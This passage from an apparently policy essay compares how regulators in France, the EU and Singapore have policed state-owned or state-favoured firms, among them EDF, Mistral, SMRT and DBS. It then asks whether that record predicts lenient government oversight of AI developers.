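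Those shareholders had usefully challenged the government. In early 2022, ministers ordered EDF to sell more electricity cheaply to its competitors to hold down household bills, which cost the company about €8 billion. Employees who held shares complained to prosecutors, and EDF took the state to court. After the purchase, no outside investor was left to complain if ministers put another aim ahead of the company's interests. In March 2025, the government decided to replace EDF's chief executive, Luc Rémont, after disagreements over electricity prices for industry and the new reactors.

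Full ownership does not give ministers any direct power over ASN. But in February 2023, while the purchase was still going through, the government announced that it would abolish the IRSN and merge most of its work into ASN. The stated aim was to "streamline the examination process" (Batinfo, *The unions denounce a too sudden and harmful reform*). Parliament first rejected the idea, then passed it in a law dated 21 May 2024 (ASNR, 2025). The new authority, the ASNR, began work on 1 January 2025. According to a record from the Assemblée nationale, it was to combine 1,600 employees of the institute with 500 officials from ASN.

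The critics mostly feared losing a second opinion. The IRSN was a separate body that published its technical advice, so outsiders could see when ASN had decided against that advice. One chairman now heads both groups, and experts who disagree with a decision may find it harder to say so in public. The unions warned that the merger would unsettle both organisations just when the reactor programme would give them more work. Lorino, a scholar who writes about public participation in nuclear safety, asks whether concerns about cost and delay will now come before safety, and whether the authority will remain as open to the public.

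Supporters replied that the merger would help to prevent accidents. The Assemblée nationale's record describes accident prevention as the law's basic purpose, ahead of any administrative or budgetary aim. Supporters could also cite the American Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has its own engineers, an arrangement nobody regards as a conflict of interest. Parliament required internal rules to distinguish expert assessment from decision-making, and ASNR's *ASN Annual report 2024* notes that the authority's commission adopted them in January 2025.

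Both bodies were already independent of EDF, so the merger did not mix owner with regulator. The danger is that the government wanted faster reviews because it wanted reactors, and in Benson's American data, longer reviews of operating licences are associated with fewer safety events later. In its report on 2025, ASNR promises safety requirements "proportionate to the issues at stake" and acknowledges that time and resources are limited for both itself and the firms it oversees. These statements are sensible, but a regulator that had become afraid to be strict could also make them. Inspectors from other countries will audit ASNR in 2027, which should give a better indication of whether it has.

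### New champions and established ones

The most useful difference between the blood test and reactor closure cases is the age of the champion. The French state protected the blood test firm, which was still trying to enter a market, but let the reactor firm, which had supplied most of the country's electricity for decades, lose billions.

A reasonable explanation is that a delay of a few months can leave a new product without customers, so officials who want a national supplier may see an inspection as a threat to the whole project. An established firm can survive a stoppage. EDF had a captive market, and its reactors would still be worth a great deal after the repairs. It also had far more to lose from an accident than a new company with one plant.

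The cases also differ in how independent the authorities were. The National Health Laboratory took instructions from the government in 1985, while ASN had legal independence in 2016 and 2022. Within the nuclear industry too, the safety authority became more independent as the industry aged. In 1979, when the industry was young and the inspectors worked in the industry ministry, the safety service let new reactors start up with cracks.

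The reactor at Flamanville helps a little to distinguish the two explanations, because EDF was building it while ASN was independent. In 2017 ASN accepted the reactor's pressure vessel although its steel contained too much carbon, on condition that EDF later replaced the lid. EDF had already installed the vessel, and rejecting it might have ended the project, so critics suspected that cost had influenced the decision. But tests had shown that the steel was strong enough. In 2019 ASN ordered EDF to repair eight badly made welds that were very hard to reach, which added years of delay and about €1.5 billion to the cost. An independent authority could evidently delay a new plant, at least when an established company owned it.

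Legal independence therefore probably explains part of the difference. France has not yet had a case in which an independent safety authority could have put a young national champion out of business by refusing it something it needed.

### Mistral and the AI Act

Mistral was founded in Paris in April 2023 and became a national champion almost immediately. Macron made it the standard-bearer of French innovation, according to FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026). The company was seven months old when EU negotiators reached the hardest part of the AI Act, the rules for general-purpose models.

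In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. They proposed that developers publish information about each model and follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. French ministers argued that strict rules would stop Europe from producing competitors to the American companies. Mistral made much the same case. Cédric O, a former minister who was in charge of digital affairs until 2022, advised the company and owned shares in it while he argued publicly for lighter rules.

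France got only part of what it wanted, because the December 2023 agreement kept binding duties and fines. All providers of general-purpose models would have to supply technical information, with some exemptions for open models. Heavier duties, such as testing for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents, would apply to models that pose a systemic risk. The law presumes such a risk when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, far more than Mistral had used for any model it had released by then. Macron complained about the deal within days, but France voted for it in February 2024.

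As in 1985, a government shaped safety policy to favour a young national firm. In 1985 officials could settle the matter in one meeting in Paris, but this time France had to make its case to 26 other governments and the European Parliament, and it partly lost. Thierry Breton, the European commissioner responsible for the law and himself French, accused Mistral of defending its own business rather than the public interest.

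France has since focused mostly on other parts of the law. In November 2025 it joined Germany in asking for a one-year delay to the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. The EU postponed most of these rules to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the proposal for this delay did not change the powers over general-purpose models. Mistral signed the voluntary code of practice for such models in July 2025, the same month its chief executive joined other business leaders in asking for a two-year pause.

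The French state has become a bigger customer for French AI. In June 2026 it barred officials from using ChatGPT and gave them a French model instead, as Imperatrice reported in *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (2026). This is traditional procurement that guarantees a national supplier a market. It also gives the government a reason to dislike any order that would take a French model out of use, because its own offices would lose access.

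### France's evaluation institute

France opened a national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, on 31 January 2025. It coordinates four existing bodies: the state cybersecurity agency (ANSSI), the computer science institute Inria, a group of government experts on digital regulation (PEReN), and the national measurement laboratory (LNE) (LNE, 2025). Their joint tasks are to evaluate models, make advanced ones secure and support regulators. LNE has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems. INESIA has no inspectors with legal powers, and it cannot fine a developer or stop a release.

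Two parts of government lead the institute. One is the general secretariat for defence and national security, which, as Indiplomacy notes, belongs to the prime minister's office. The other is the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise, whose job is to help French companies grow. The economy minister also oversees the state's half of Bpifrance, the public bank that holds shares in Mistral. One minister is therefore responsible for promotion, ownership and part of the evaluation. This is barely more separation than the nuclear safety service of 1973 had, though it matters less because the institute has so little power to misuse.

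The state has spent much more on spreading AI than on testing it. An audit on the government information site Vie publique put public investment in the national AI strategy at €1.1 billion between 2023 and 2025. In September 2026 Inria began a €13.5 million programme to study the safety and reliability of AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). The programme's budget is about an eightieth of the investment in the strategy, though this comparison leaves out what INESIA's members spend from their ordinary budgets.

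The French government has given AI safety higher priority in recent months. Macron invited researchers and companies to the Élysée palace to discuss it on 9 November 2026, according to Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). INESIA published its first output on 7 December. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) presents this as an attempt by France, which is far behind the United States and China in building models, to gain influence over AI safety. If so, France has a national interest in being good at evaluation. That could make INESIA stronger, though the test will be whether it publishes an unflattering result about a French model.

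### Enforcement from Brussels

The main regulator for general-purpose models, however, is the EU's AI Office rather than a French authority. It has policed providers of these models since August 2026 and can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The €15 million limit applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million, so a small developer could face a larger fine relative to its turnover than a large one.

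A French minister who wanted to protect Mistral could not stall its file, because the file is in Brussels, and could not cut the AI Office's budget or replace its head. This separation is firmer than any France achieved at home, and French governments agreed to it even though they had wanted softer rules.

The AI Office has begun to use its powers, but gently. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* quotes a Commission official promising providers a "constructive dialogue". Lawfare cites a report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising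 general-purpose models by 2030.

Moving enforcement to Brussels also doesn't remove every conflict of interest. The AI Office has units that promote European AI alongside the one that deals with safety, and the European Commission wants Europe to have developers that can compete with American ones, with Mistral the obvious candidate. The Commission owns no shares in Mistral, but a regulator that promotes an industry can have a conflict of interest without owning any of it. The US Atomic Energy Commission was slow to regulate nuclear power stations even though it didn't own most of them.

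The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so the French state keeps oversight of such systems in France. The French armed forces signed a framework agreement with Mistral in December 2025. If Mistral built a model solely for them, the French state would be the customer, a part-owner of the developer and the only government able to inspect the model.

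## Arm's-length ownership in Singapore

France put distance between owner and regulator mainly by moving regulation out of the ministries and then, for AI, to Brussels. Singapore's government instead transferred its stakes in 35 companies to a new holding company, Temasek, in 1974 and told it to manage them commercially.

### Temasek and the finance minister

The finance minister owns all of Temasek, and Temasek owns much of the country's infrastructure. Temasek typically owns at least 20% of each of its main Singaporean companies, according to its *Our Entities*. It owns about half of the telephone company Singtel, more than half of Singapore Airlines, and all of the port operator PSA and the railway operator SMRT. Singaporeans call such firms government-linked companies. The listed ones made up 37% of the stock exchange's value between 2008 and 2013, according to *State-Owned Enterprises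 in Singapore* by Tan, Puchniak and Varottil.

The constitution limits what the minister can do with these shares. *The State as Shareholder*, by Sim, Thomson and Yeong, explains that the minister can appoint or remove a Temasek director only with the approval of Singapore's president, whom voters elect separately. The board needs the same approval to appoint or remove the chief executive, and to spend wealth that Temasek built up before the current government's term. Temasek must also sell its investments at a fair market price, so a minister could not have it sell a company cheaply to a friend.

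Temasek describes itself as "not state-directed". It says the government has no nominees on its board and no part in its business decisions, except to protect past reserves. It also says it doesn't direct the operations of the companies it owns. If both claims are true, ministers are two steps removed from those companies' operating decisions, such as those about trains or telephone exchanges.

These rules protect the country's savings and have little to do with safety. They also don't stop a minister from phoning Temasek's chairman. A minister who wanted to overrule the company could replace its directors if the president agreed, but would have to do so openly.

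Critics reply that a minister would seldom need to give orders, because the same small elite runs the government and its companies. Temasek broadly meets the OECD's standard on separation because no serving politician sits on its board, but former politicians do. Lim Boon Heng, its chairman from 2013 to 2025, had been a cabinet minister and chairman of the ruling People's Action Party. His successor, Teo Chee Hean, had been deputy prime minister. Ho Ching was chief executive from January 2004 to 2021, and her husband, Lee Hsien Loong, was prime minister for all but the first seven months of that time. Until late 2007 he was also finance minister, the office that holds all of Temasek's shares.

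SMRT's last three chief executives also came from senior public posts. Two had commanded the armed forces, and the third, Ngien Hoon Ping, had run the Land Transport Authority (LTA), which regulates SMRT. Two heads of China's railway regulator also went on to run a company it regulated.

None of this proves that ministers interfere, and interference would be hard to prove, because a chairman who spent years in the cabinet knows what the cabinet wants without being told.

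### What the studies measure

Government-linked companies have done well as businesses. Tan and colleagues cite a 2003 International Monetary Fund working paper that found investors valued them about 20% more highly than other Singaporean companies, after adjusting for industry, size, monopoly power, profitability and bankruptcy risk. They also cite a 2006 study by James Ang and David Ding, which found that these companies earned better returns and spent less per dollar of sales. Most research on other countries, by contrast, finds state-owned firms less efficient than private ones.

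Singapore's government-linked companies also appear to have more independent boards than other companies. Sim and colleagues compared governance scores from 2009 to 2013 and found that 64% of directors at government-linked companies were independent, against 48% at other companies. An independent or non-executive chairman led 74% of boards at government-linked companies, against 28% at the others.

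These numbers are weak evidence about safety. SMRT was a listed government-linked company in all five of those years, and in the third it had two of the worst breakdowns in its history. Low spending isn't necessarily good in a railway either, because an operator that puts off maintenance looks efficient until something breaks. Hart and colleagues expected private owners to cut costs in this way.

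### SMRT's breakdowns

SMRT runs most of Singapore's metro. Its shares come under the finance minister, while its regulator, the Land Transport Authority (LTA), comes under the transport minister. The table lists SMRT's main failures since 2011, with the LTA's fines in Singapore dollars (S$1 is roughly three-quarters of a US dollar).

| Date | What happened | Commuters affected | What investigators found | Fine |
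| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2011 | Two breakdowns in three days | More than 200,000 | Poor maintenance | S$2 million |
| July 2015 | Power failure on two lines | 413,000 | A water leak that SMRT had noticed in June | S$5.4 million |
| March 2016 | A train killed two trainees on the track | 16,500 | Staff had ignored the rules for entering the track | S$400,000 |
| October 2017 | A tunnel flooded | 231,000 | Staff had falsified maintenance records | S$1.5 million |
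| September 2024 | A part fell off a train and wrecked the track | About 2.6 million over six days | An overdue overhaul | S$2.4 million |

Before 2011 the LTA was lenient. It had been able to impose fines of up to S$1 million since 2000, but its largest had been S$390,000 (Tan, *Stiffer fines for MRT breaches*, 2012). After two train breakdowns in December 2011, a public inquiry concluded that adequate maintenance would have prevented both (Tan, *Maintenance lapses main cause of train breakdowns*, 2012). SMRT's chief executive resigned, and the LTA imposed the maximum fine (Mass Transit, *Singapore*). The transport minister told Parliament that his own ministry and the LTA shared the blame (Tan, *Government accepts responsibility for December MRT incidents*, 2012). Ministers had good reason to look strict, because in May 2011 the PAP had won its lowest share of the vote since independence.

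In 2014 Parliament raised the maximum fine to 10% of a line's annual fare revenue. After the power failure of July 2015, a bank's analyst calculated that SMRT could be fined about S$50 million but predicted a fine of S$1 million to S$2 million, according to Malay Mail (2015). The LTA fined SMRT S$5.4 million, which Malay Mail (2025) still listed as the record. *Singapore issues hefty fine after maintenance failures halt metro*, in The Construction Index, reported that SMRT had found water seeping into the tunnel weeks before the failure and had not repaired the leak.

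The state reorganised the industry in 2016. The LTA announced that it would take over SMRT's operating assets, such as trains and signals. *LTA's July 2016 Decision*, in HKS Student Policy Review, calls this step unprecedented. Temasek, already the majority shareholder, bought out the other shareholders for more than S$1 billion. The buyout freed SMRT from stock-market pressure, but the asset transfer meant that the regulator owned the equipment whose upkeep it was judging.

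The flood a year later was the most worrying of these failures, because the team responsible for maintaining the tunnel's pumps had signed records for work it had not done. The pumps needed maintenance every three months, and the team signed the false records between December 2016 and June 2017, according to Coconuts' *MRT tunnel flooding*. The LTA had not inspected the pumps closely because it considered them simple and low-risk. It told SMRT to check them on 29 September, according to Khaw's *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question*, but the tunnel flooded eight days later.

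The minister refused to hold another public inquiry, saying the cause was clear (Lim, *Transport Minister Khaw outlines plans to prevent flooding of MRT tunnels again*, 2017). SMRT held its own inquiry and dismissed eight people, five of them technicians. An outside inquiry might have examined why nobody higher up had noticed and why the regulator had trusted the paperwork.

### The 2024 fine

On 25 September 2024 an overheated axle box, the housing that holds the end of an axle, came off a train on the East-West Line. Nobody was hurt, but repairs took six days. SMRT was supposed to overhaul such trains every 500,000 kilometres. It had extended the interval to 575,000 in 2022 and to 750,000 in August 2024, without a detailed engineering and risk assessment, according to the Land Transport Authority's *LTA Completes Investigation into the Cause of East-West Line Service Disruption* (2025).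 The train had run 690,000 kilometres since its last overhaul. A heat sensor that SMRT had installed on its own initiative had detected the high temperature before the accident.

The LTA first proposed a fine of S$3 million. After SMRT objected, the LTA cut the fine to S$2.4 million and ordered the company to spend at least S$600,000 on improvements. The LTA explained in its *LTA Media Statement on Imposition of Financial Penalty on SMRT* (2025) that the pandemic had made spare parts hard to get. The acting transport minister later told Parliament that there were no grounds for action against individuals because investigators had found no crime (Siow, *Actions Against Senior Management and Technical Personnel for Lapses*, 2025).

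The regulator, the LTA, had an interest in the outcome. SMRT was still running the old trains because the new ones, which the LTA had ordered, had arrived a year and a half late, so a harsh verdict on SMRT would have raised questions about the LTA's role. The LTA had been in a similar position in November 2017, when two trains collided at Joo Koon station. It cleared SMRT and blamed the software of a new signalling system, which the LTA had bought. Both findings may well be right, but the public has to take them partly on trust.

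Fines per affected commuter were lower after Temasek took full ownership. The LTA fined SMRT nearly S$10 per affected commuter in 2011 and S$13 in 2015, but S$6.50 in 2017 and less than S$1 in 2024. The regulator may have grown more lenient, but these are only four cases with different causes, and the fine for a seven-hour breakdown in 2008, before the takeover, was also about S$7 per commuter.

The fines are small relative to SMRT's revenue but not to its profit. SMRT Trains made a profit of S$12.8 million in its latest financial year, nearly double the previous year's, according to CNA's *SMRT Trains profit nearly doubles* (2026). The 2024 failure also cost the company more than S$10 million in repairs, replacement buses and free travel. This was over four times the fine, so the stoppage was the larger penalty, as it was for the American reactors. The fines go into a fund that helps poor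 families pay for public transport, so some of the money presumably returns to SMRT as fares.

The metro is very reliable by international standards. In September 2026 its trains ran an average of 3.38 million kilometres between failures, a record and more than three times the official target (CNA, *MRT reliability hits another record high in September*, 2026). However, this measure counts a six-day stoppage and a short delay as one failure each, so it is a poor guide to rare, severe failures.

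After 15 rail disruptions between July and September 2025, the government set up a taskforce led by the LTA's chief executive. Its members included the heads of both train operators, according to SMRT. The Rail Reliability Taskforce (2025) recommended that the regulator and the operators exchange staff more often. This should give inspectors a better technical understanding of trains, of the kind American officials lack about AI, but it will also bring regulators even closer to the companies they police.

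### The SingHealth breach

In June and July 2018, hackers copied the personal details of 1.5 million patients of SingHealth, Singapore's largest group of public hospitals and clinics, and the prescription records of about 160,000 of those patients, including the prime minister. IT staff had noticed suspicious activity weeks before, but a manager put off reporting it. OpenAI's staff misjudged their June alert in much the same way.

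In January 2019 the data protection commission fined SingHealth S$250,000 over a data breach, and fined the company that ran its computers S$750,000. These were the largest fines it had ever imposed, and the law then allowed no more than S$1 million for each organisation. The state owned both bodies (through a health holding company, not Temasek), so the case counts against the idea that a government won't punish organisations it owns. But the fines cost the government little, because the money stayed in the public sector, and leniency would have been embarrassing after the breach had been front-page news for months.

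The commission could impose these fines only because the government had set up its hospitals and their computer services as companies. Singapore's data protection law does not apply to ministries and other public agencies. An AI developer within a ministry could likewise be exempt from laws that would apply to it if it were a state-owned company.

### Keppel's bribes

Keppel, an engineering group about one-fifth owned by Temasek, is a harder case for supporters of the model. Between 2001 and 2014, Keppel's rig-building subsidiary paid about US$55 million in bribes to win contracts in Brazil. In December 2017, the subsidiary agreed to pay US$422 million to settle the case with American, Brazilian and Singaporean authorities, with up to a quarter due to Singapore.

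The company paid large penalties, but in January 2023 Singapore's anti-corruption bureau gave six former senior managers "stern warnings" instead of prosecuting them. Opposition politicians asked why, since the company had already admitted the bribes. The government answered that the evidence was not strong enough, partly because important witnesses were abroad and could not be made to testify. In the United States, a former lawyer for the subsidiary had pleaded guilty in 2017.

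Protection is hard to distinguish from a weak case without seeing the evidence. The bureau answers to the prime minister, which does not help its credibility, but it has pursued senior members of the government. In October 2024 a court jailed S. Iswaran, a former transport minister, for a year, mostly for accepting expensive gifts from businessmen. Keppel's foreign business probably did more than Singapore's ownership arrangements to expose the bribery, because the Brazilian and American authorities were investigating corruption around Brazil's state oil company.

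### Fines on state-linked and private firms

Singapore has too few similar private firms for a study like Konisky and Teodoro's. In railways, the LTA fined SMRT S$1.6 million in 2014 for several incidents and its rival SBS Transit S$50,000 for a 40-minute disruption, according to Malay Mail (2014). SMRT's larger fine does not look like favouritism, but the incidents were too different to compare directly. In telecommunications, Temasek or companies linked to it have been major shareholders in the three oldest mobile operators, so there are hardly any other operators to compare them with.

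Data protection fines allow a rough comparison between state-owned and private organisations. In 2025 the commission fined Marina Bay Sands, a private casino resort, S$315,000 after a leak of about 665,000 customers' details. That is about 47 cents per person, compared with about 67 cents for the SingHealth fines. Medical records are more sensitive, so one would expect the SingHealth figure to be higher.

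Banking offers the closest comparison. In June 2023 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank and financial regulator, fined four institutions for weak checks on customers linked to Wirecard, a German payments company that had collapsed in a fraud. DBS, whose largest shareholder is Temasek, paid S$2.6 million, while the three private firms paid between S$200,000 and S$600,000. DBS's breaches may have been worse, but the regulator did not spare it. The fines were also in the normal range for the industry. In July 2025 the same regulator fined nine financial institutions a total of S$27.45 million, an average of about S$3 million each, as Lim notes in *Assurance as Infrastructure*.

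In November 2023 the Monetary Authority of Singapore went further and barred DBS from buying new businesses or making non-essential changes to its computer systems for six months, because its online banking kept failing. This resembles an AI regulator making a developer stop releasing products until it has fixed its safeguards. The authority issued the order even though the roles of regulator and owner were hardly separate on paper, since its chairman at the time, Lawrence Wong, was also Temasek's sole shareholder as finance minister.

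The enforcement theory can explain these results without assuming that Singapore is unusually virtuous. A bank outage or a stranded train annoys hundreds of thousands of voters at once, which makes it politically difficult for the regulator to tolerate. The evidence is weaker for harm that nobody notices. For example, SMRT's pump records were false for months before flooding revealed the problem.

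### AI in 2026

Singapore separates the roles less in AI than in railways. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) both develops and regulates the digital industry, and the data protection commission that fined SingHealth is part of IMDA. This combination has not prevented large fines, since IMDA's predecessor fined Singtel a record S$6 million in 2014 after a fire cut off customers. But both fines enforced binding rules, and Singapore has few such rules for AI.

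*Governing intelligence* (Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde, 2025) calls Singapore's approach "quasi-regulatory", meaning that the government influences companies through guidance they are free to ignore. IMDA published its first model framework for AI in 2019, one for generative AI in 2024, and one for AI agents in 2026. The agent framework advises companies to limit what an agent can access, decide which actions need a person's approval, and keep monitoring the agent after deployment.

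Testing is mostly voluntary too. IMDA developed AI Verify, a set of tests that a company can use to check its systems against principles such as fairness and safety. A related scheme that pairs companies with independent testers had covered 30 applications by May 2026, according to the Singapore government's updated AI strategy. In the same document, the government says it is still assessing whether it needs a general AI law. It can legislate quickly, as it did in 2024, when Parliament took about five weeks to ban deepfakes of election candidates.

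The state also builds models. AI Singapore, a national research programme, makes SEA-LION, a family of language models for Southeast Asian languages, and the research agency A*STAR leads work on MERaLiON, which handles speech. IMDA helped launch the programme that funds both, so it promotes models that it would probably also have to assess. This dual role matters little so far because the models are open and fairly small. The national research supercomputer described in the strategy has 320 advanced Nvidia chips, less than a tenth of the number India lent to Sarvam. SEA-LION also builds partly on models from companies such as Google, and those companies did much of the original safety work.

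Singapore has no frontier developer, so nobody has seen IMDA hold back a powerful model that the government wanted. Arm's-length ownership would matter most in that situation. In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026), the minister for digital development compared AI to aircraft, saying that Singapore makes no airliners but has to care about their safety because so many pass through its airport. The comparison is fair, except that Singapore can forbid an unsafe aircraft to land. Lim points out that Singapore's approach works through the companies that use AI there, so it would struggle with a failure inside a foreign model or an attack from abroad.

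Singapore's state investors have closer ties to frontier AI developers than its regulators do. GIC, another state investor, co-led a funding round for Anthropic in February 2026. If a Temasek company built a frontier model in Singapore, the same few people would be involved in owning, promoting and overseeing it. Lawrence Wong, now prime minister, chairs the National AI Council, whose task is to speed up the use of AI, and he presented the 2026 budget as finance minister.

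### What is hard to copy

In about 2014, China decided to create thirty companies modelled on Temasek by 2020. Tan and colleagues doubted that this would work, because they think the model depends on Singapore's unusual history. When the PAP took office in 1959, its hold on power was weak, and it had to provide jobs and housing to keep its voters. A state company that lost money or served as a reward for supporters would have threatened the party's survival. Most governments are under much less pressure when they create state-owned firms.

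Singapore's small size also helps. It is a single city of about six million people, so a stalled train quickly becomes national news. It has only one level of government, so no local officials can shield a plant from the national government, as happens in China, and regulators don't have to enforce rules from a distance.

Many of its companies also sell abroad. A careless airline or port would lose customers to Hong Kong or Dubai, and foreign prosecutors can act when Singapore's do not, as they did in Keppel's case. SMRT lacks this outside pressure because its passengers can't switch to another country's metro. Its captive market probably helps explain why it has the weakest safety record of the companies discussed here.

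The civil service is honest and well paid, and Transparency International regularly ranks Singapore among the five least corrupt countries. This makes close ties between regulators and companies less dangerous than they would be elsewhere, but an honest official can still trust a former colleague too much.

Long one-party rule is the condition that democracies would find hardest to copy, and many would not want to. The PAP has governed since 1959, so it expects to still be in office when the effects of neglected maintenance appear, and it can't blame its predecessors. That gives ministers a reason to let Temasek and the regulators do their work. But the opposition has never been strong enough to force an inquiry that the government did not want. The arrangement might not survive a change of leadership, as with the capable one-leader oil states that Thurber, Hults and Heller studied.

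The United States changes its governing party often, and its president has already dismissed a nuclear regulator whose term had not ended. An American holding company for AI shares could have its board replaced after each election, even if it had the same charter as Temasek.

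## Whether the record carries over to AI

Railways, reactors and waterworks are very different from language models, so it takes several steps to get from their history to a prediction about how a government would police its own AI developer. The argument has four premises:

1. Regulators policed state-owned and state-favoured firms differently from private ones, usually more gently.
2. Ownership or favour caused the difference, not the country, the industry or the age of the plant.
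3. The same causes act on AI developers.
4. Nothing particular to AI cancels them.

If all four are true, a government will probably police an AI developer that it owns or favours less strictly than a similar one that it doesn't. The argument doesn't establish how careful the developer itself would be.

An argument with four plausible premises can still be weak. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be only 41%. The conclusion might still be true, since a government could oversee its AI developer leniently for reasons that never applied to a railway, but then the history would not be a reason to expect it.

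### Gentler policing

The statistics support the first premise less strongly than the individual cases do. Konisky and Teodoro found that American regulators fined public polluters less often than private ones, but sanctioned the two about equally often when all kinds of penalty were counted. Some regulators have also been hard on firms that their own government wholly or partly owned. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept the Tennessee Valley Authority's reactors idle for years, French inspectors took EDF's reactors out of service just before a winter, and Singapore's central bank barred DBS for six months from buying new businesses. A sceptic could conclude that strict enforcement depends on the regulator rather than on who owns the firm.

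That goes too far. In each of these cases the regulator had legal independence or the firm's failure was known nationwide, and many regulators have neither advantage. Konisky and Teodoro cite earlier research finding that American courts also set lower civil penalties for government-owned violators. Government-owned firms usually seem to be punished less for breaking the rules, unless an independent regulator or an angry public steps in.

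### Ownership or favour

Fisman and Wang's study of Chinese workplace deaths is the main evidence against the idea that state ownership itself causes lenient oversight, because the extra deaths were associated with political connections rather than state shareholding. If connections are the cause, a private AI company whose chief executive can call the president may already have most of the protection that state ownership would bring.

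General Motors comes close to the ideal test, a company that passed into government ownership while its inspectors stayed the same. The US Treasury took about 61% of the carmaker in 2009 and sold its last shares in December 2013. Some of GM's small cars had an ignition switch that could slip while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. The federal road safety agency decided against a formal investigation in 2007, when private investors owned GM, and again in 2010, when the government was the largest shareholder. GM recalled the cars in February 2014, two months after the Treasury sold its last shares, and a compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. This timing is weak evidence that government ownership softened oversight, because the agency had been just as passive before the government owned any of GM, and the company had withheld information from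 it.

Buying shares still reliably creates political favour, because the minister who announces the purchase will look foolish if the company fails. But there is no evidence on enforcement as clean as the evidence on risk-taking from the German savings banks. The evidence therefore supports the second premise fairly well for political favour but poorly for share ownership alone.

If protection depends on the government's favour, a public stake would make the most difference at a company the government now distrusts. Anthropic, which the Pentagon has labelled a supply-chain risk, would have more protection to gain than a company already on good terms with the White House.

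### From waterworks to AI developers

In Konisky and Teodoro's theory, a town waterworks breaks rules partly because its manager has to ask politicians for money and its customers can't leave. OpenAI, by contrast, raises money from investors and competes for customers. The theory also holds that regulators may hesitate to fine a town because its residents would pay, but a government that owned 5% of OpenAI would bear only 5% of any fine. These parts of the theory apply better to a developer that a state owns outright, such as Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute.

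The theory's account of regulators applies even when the state owns only a small stake, because the size of the stake has little effect on the risk to an official's career or the power of a firm's political allies. A president who had promised households a yearly payment from AI shares would be a powerful ally whether the public held 5% or 50%. Konisky and Teodoro also suggest that regulators sympathise with the managers of public bodies as fellow public servants, but the founder of an AI company is hardly a public servant.

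### Whether a safety stop destroys value

The newsletter Scenarica argues in *The Shareholder's Brake* that state ownership creates a worse conflict of interest in AI than in older industries. It says that when a state owns a bank, a carmaker or an oil field, the regulator and the shareholder both want a healthy company. But an AI regulator sometimes has to hold a model back, which reduces the company's value in the short term, and a government shareholder would bear part of that loss.

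The newsletter Scenarica gives the example of a 5% stake in OpenAI worth $42.6 billion. It estimates that the public would lose more than $2 billion on paper if a six-month hold cut the company's value by 10%. The loss would actually be about $4.3 billion, which is still less than $13 per American.

The federal government also already has a large financial interest in these companies, because it taxes corporate profits at 21%. A 5% shareholding would raise its claim on each dollar of taxable profit to about 25%, and the 50% stake that Senator Sanders wants would raise it to about 60%. If money alone made governments lenient, they would be lenient with every profitable company, and a small stake would make little difference. A tax on profits gives the state much the same interest as a shareholding does, although Scenarica would rather tax AI companies than own them because a taxing state "can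 still afford to say no".

When the state owns shares in a developer, the loss from delaying a model is more visible. A fund manager would have to report a fall in the shares and would have a duty to object to it, whereas no official reports each quarter on the tax that the delayed model might have brought in.

Regulators and owners in older industries have often disagreed about whether to stop, so the contrast with those industries is only partly right. Closing a failed bank wipes out its shareholders, a recall costs a carmaker money, and the French reactor shutdowns of 2022 cost EDF far more than Scenarica's hypothetical hold would cost the American public.

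Stopping a reactor is worthwhile for its owner if the chance of an accident, multiplied by what the accident would cost the owner, is greater than the cost of stopping. Suppose that stopping costs $1 billion, and running the reactor carries a 2% chance of an accident that would cost the owner $100 billion because similar reactors would have to close too. The expected loss from running it is $2 billion, so the owner should stop it.

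Now suppose a three-month hold costs an AI developer $10 billion, because customers go to a rival and don't come back. Releasing the model at once carries a 5% chance of an accident that would cost the developer $40 billion. The expected loss from an accident is again $2 billion, but this time the developer does better to release.

The difference comes from competition and from who pays for accidents. EDF still had its customers when its reactors restarted, and a nuclear accident would have been ruinous for the company. Even so, Hausman warns that limited liability gives private reactor owners too little reason to prevent a catastrophe. AI developers lose more by waiting and would bear less of the damage. Stricter liability would make accidents cost developers more, and a rule that held back every developer's models equally would stop customers from switching to a competitor.

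### Six differences

Writers on AI often compare it with nuclear technology. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that do so and found that many use the comparison for purposes that don't require the two to be alike, such as learning which policies would fail for AI. Those uses are reasonable, but a forecast based on older industries is sound only if the causes of leniency there also apply to AI. AI differs from those industries in at least six ways that might matter.

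Konisky and Teodoro's theory assumes that the regulator knows exactly who is complying. AI regulators don't, because most of the experts work for the developers. In October, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* that the leading developers have begun to create a national structure for governing themselves. Inspectors who can't recognise a violation won't penalise any developer for it, so the concentration of expertise in the firms weakens enforcement overall but narrows the enforcement gap between state-backed and private developers. A state owner could lend its engineers to the inspectorate, though they might find it hard to fail their colleagues' work.

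Models also go out of date within months. A three-month review is less than 1% of a reactor's forty-year life, but a quarter of the useful life of a model that stays competitive for one year. A government that wants its developer to succeed therefore has a stronger reason to shorten a model's review than a reactor's. A delayed company gets another chance fairly soon with its next model, but on balance the speed of AI development will probably make governments more lenient with developers they favour.

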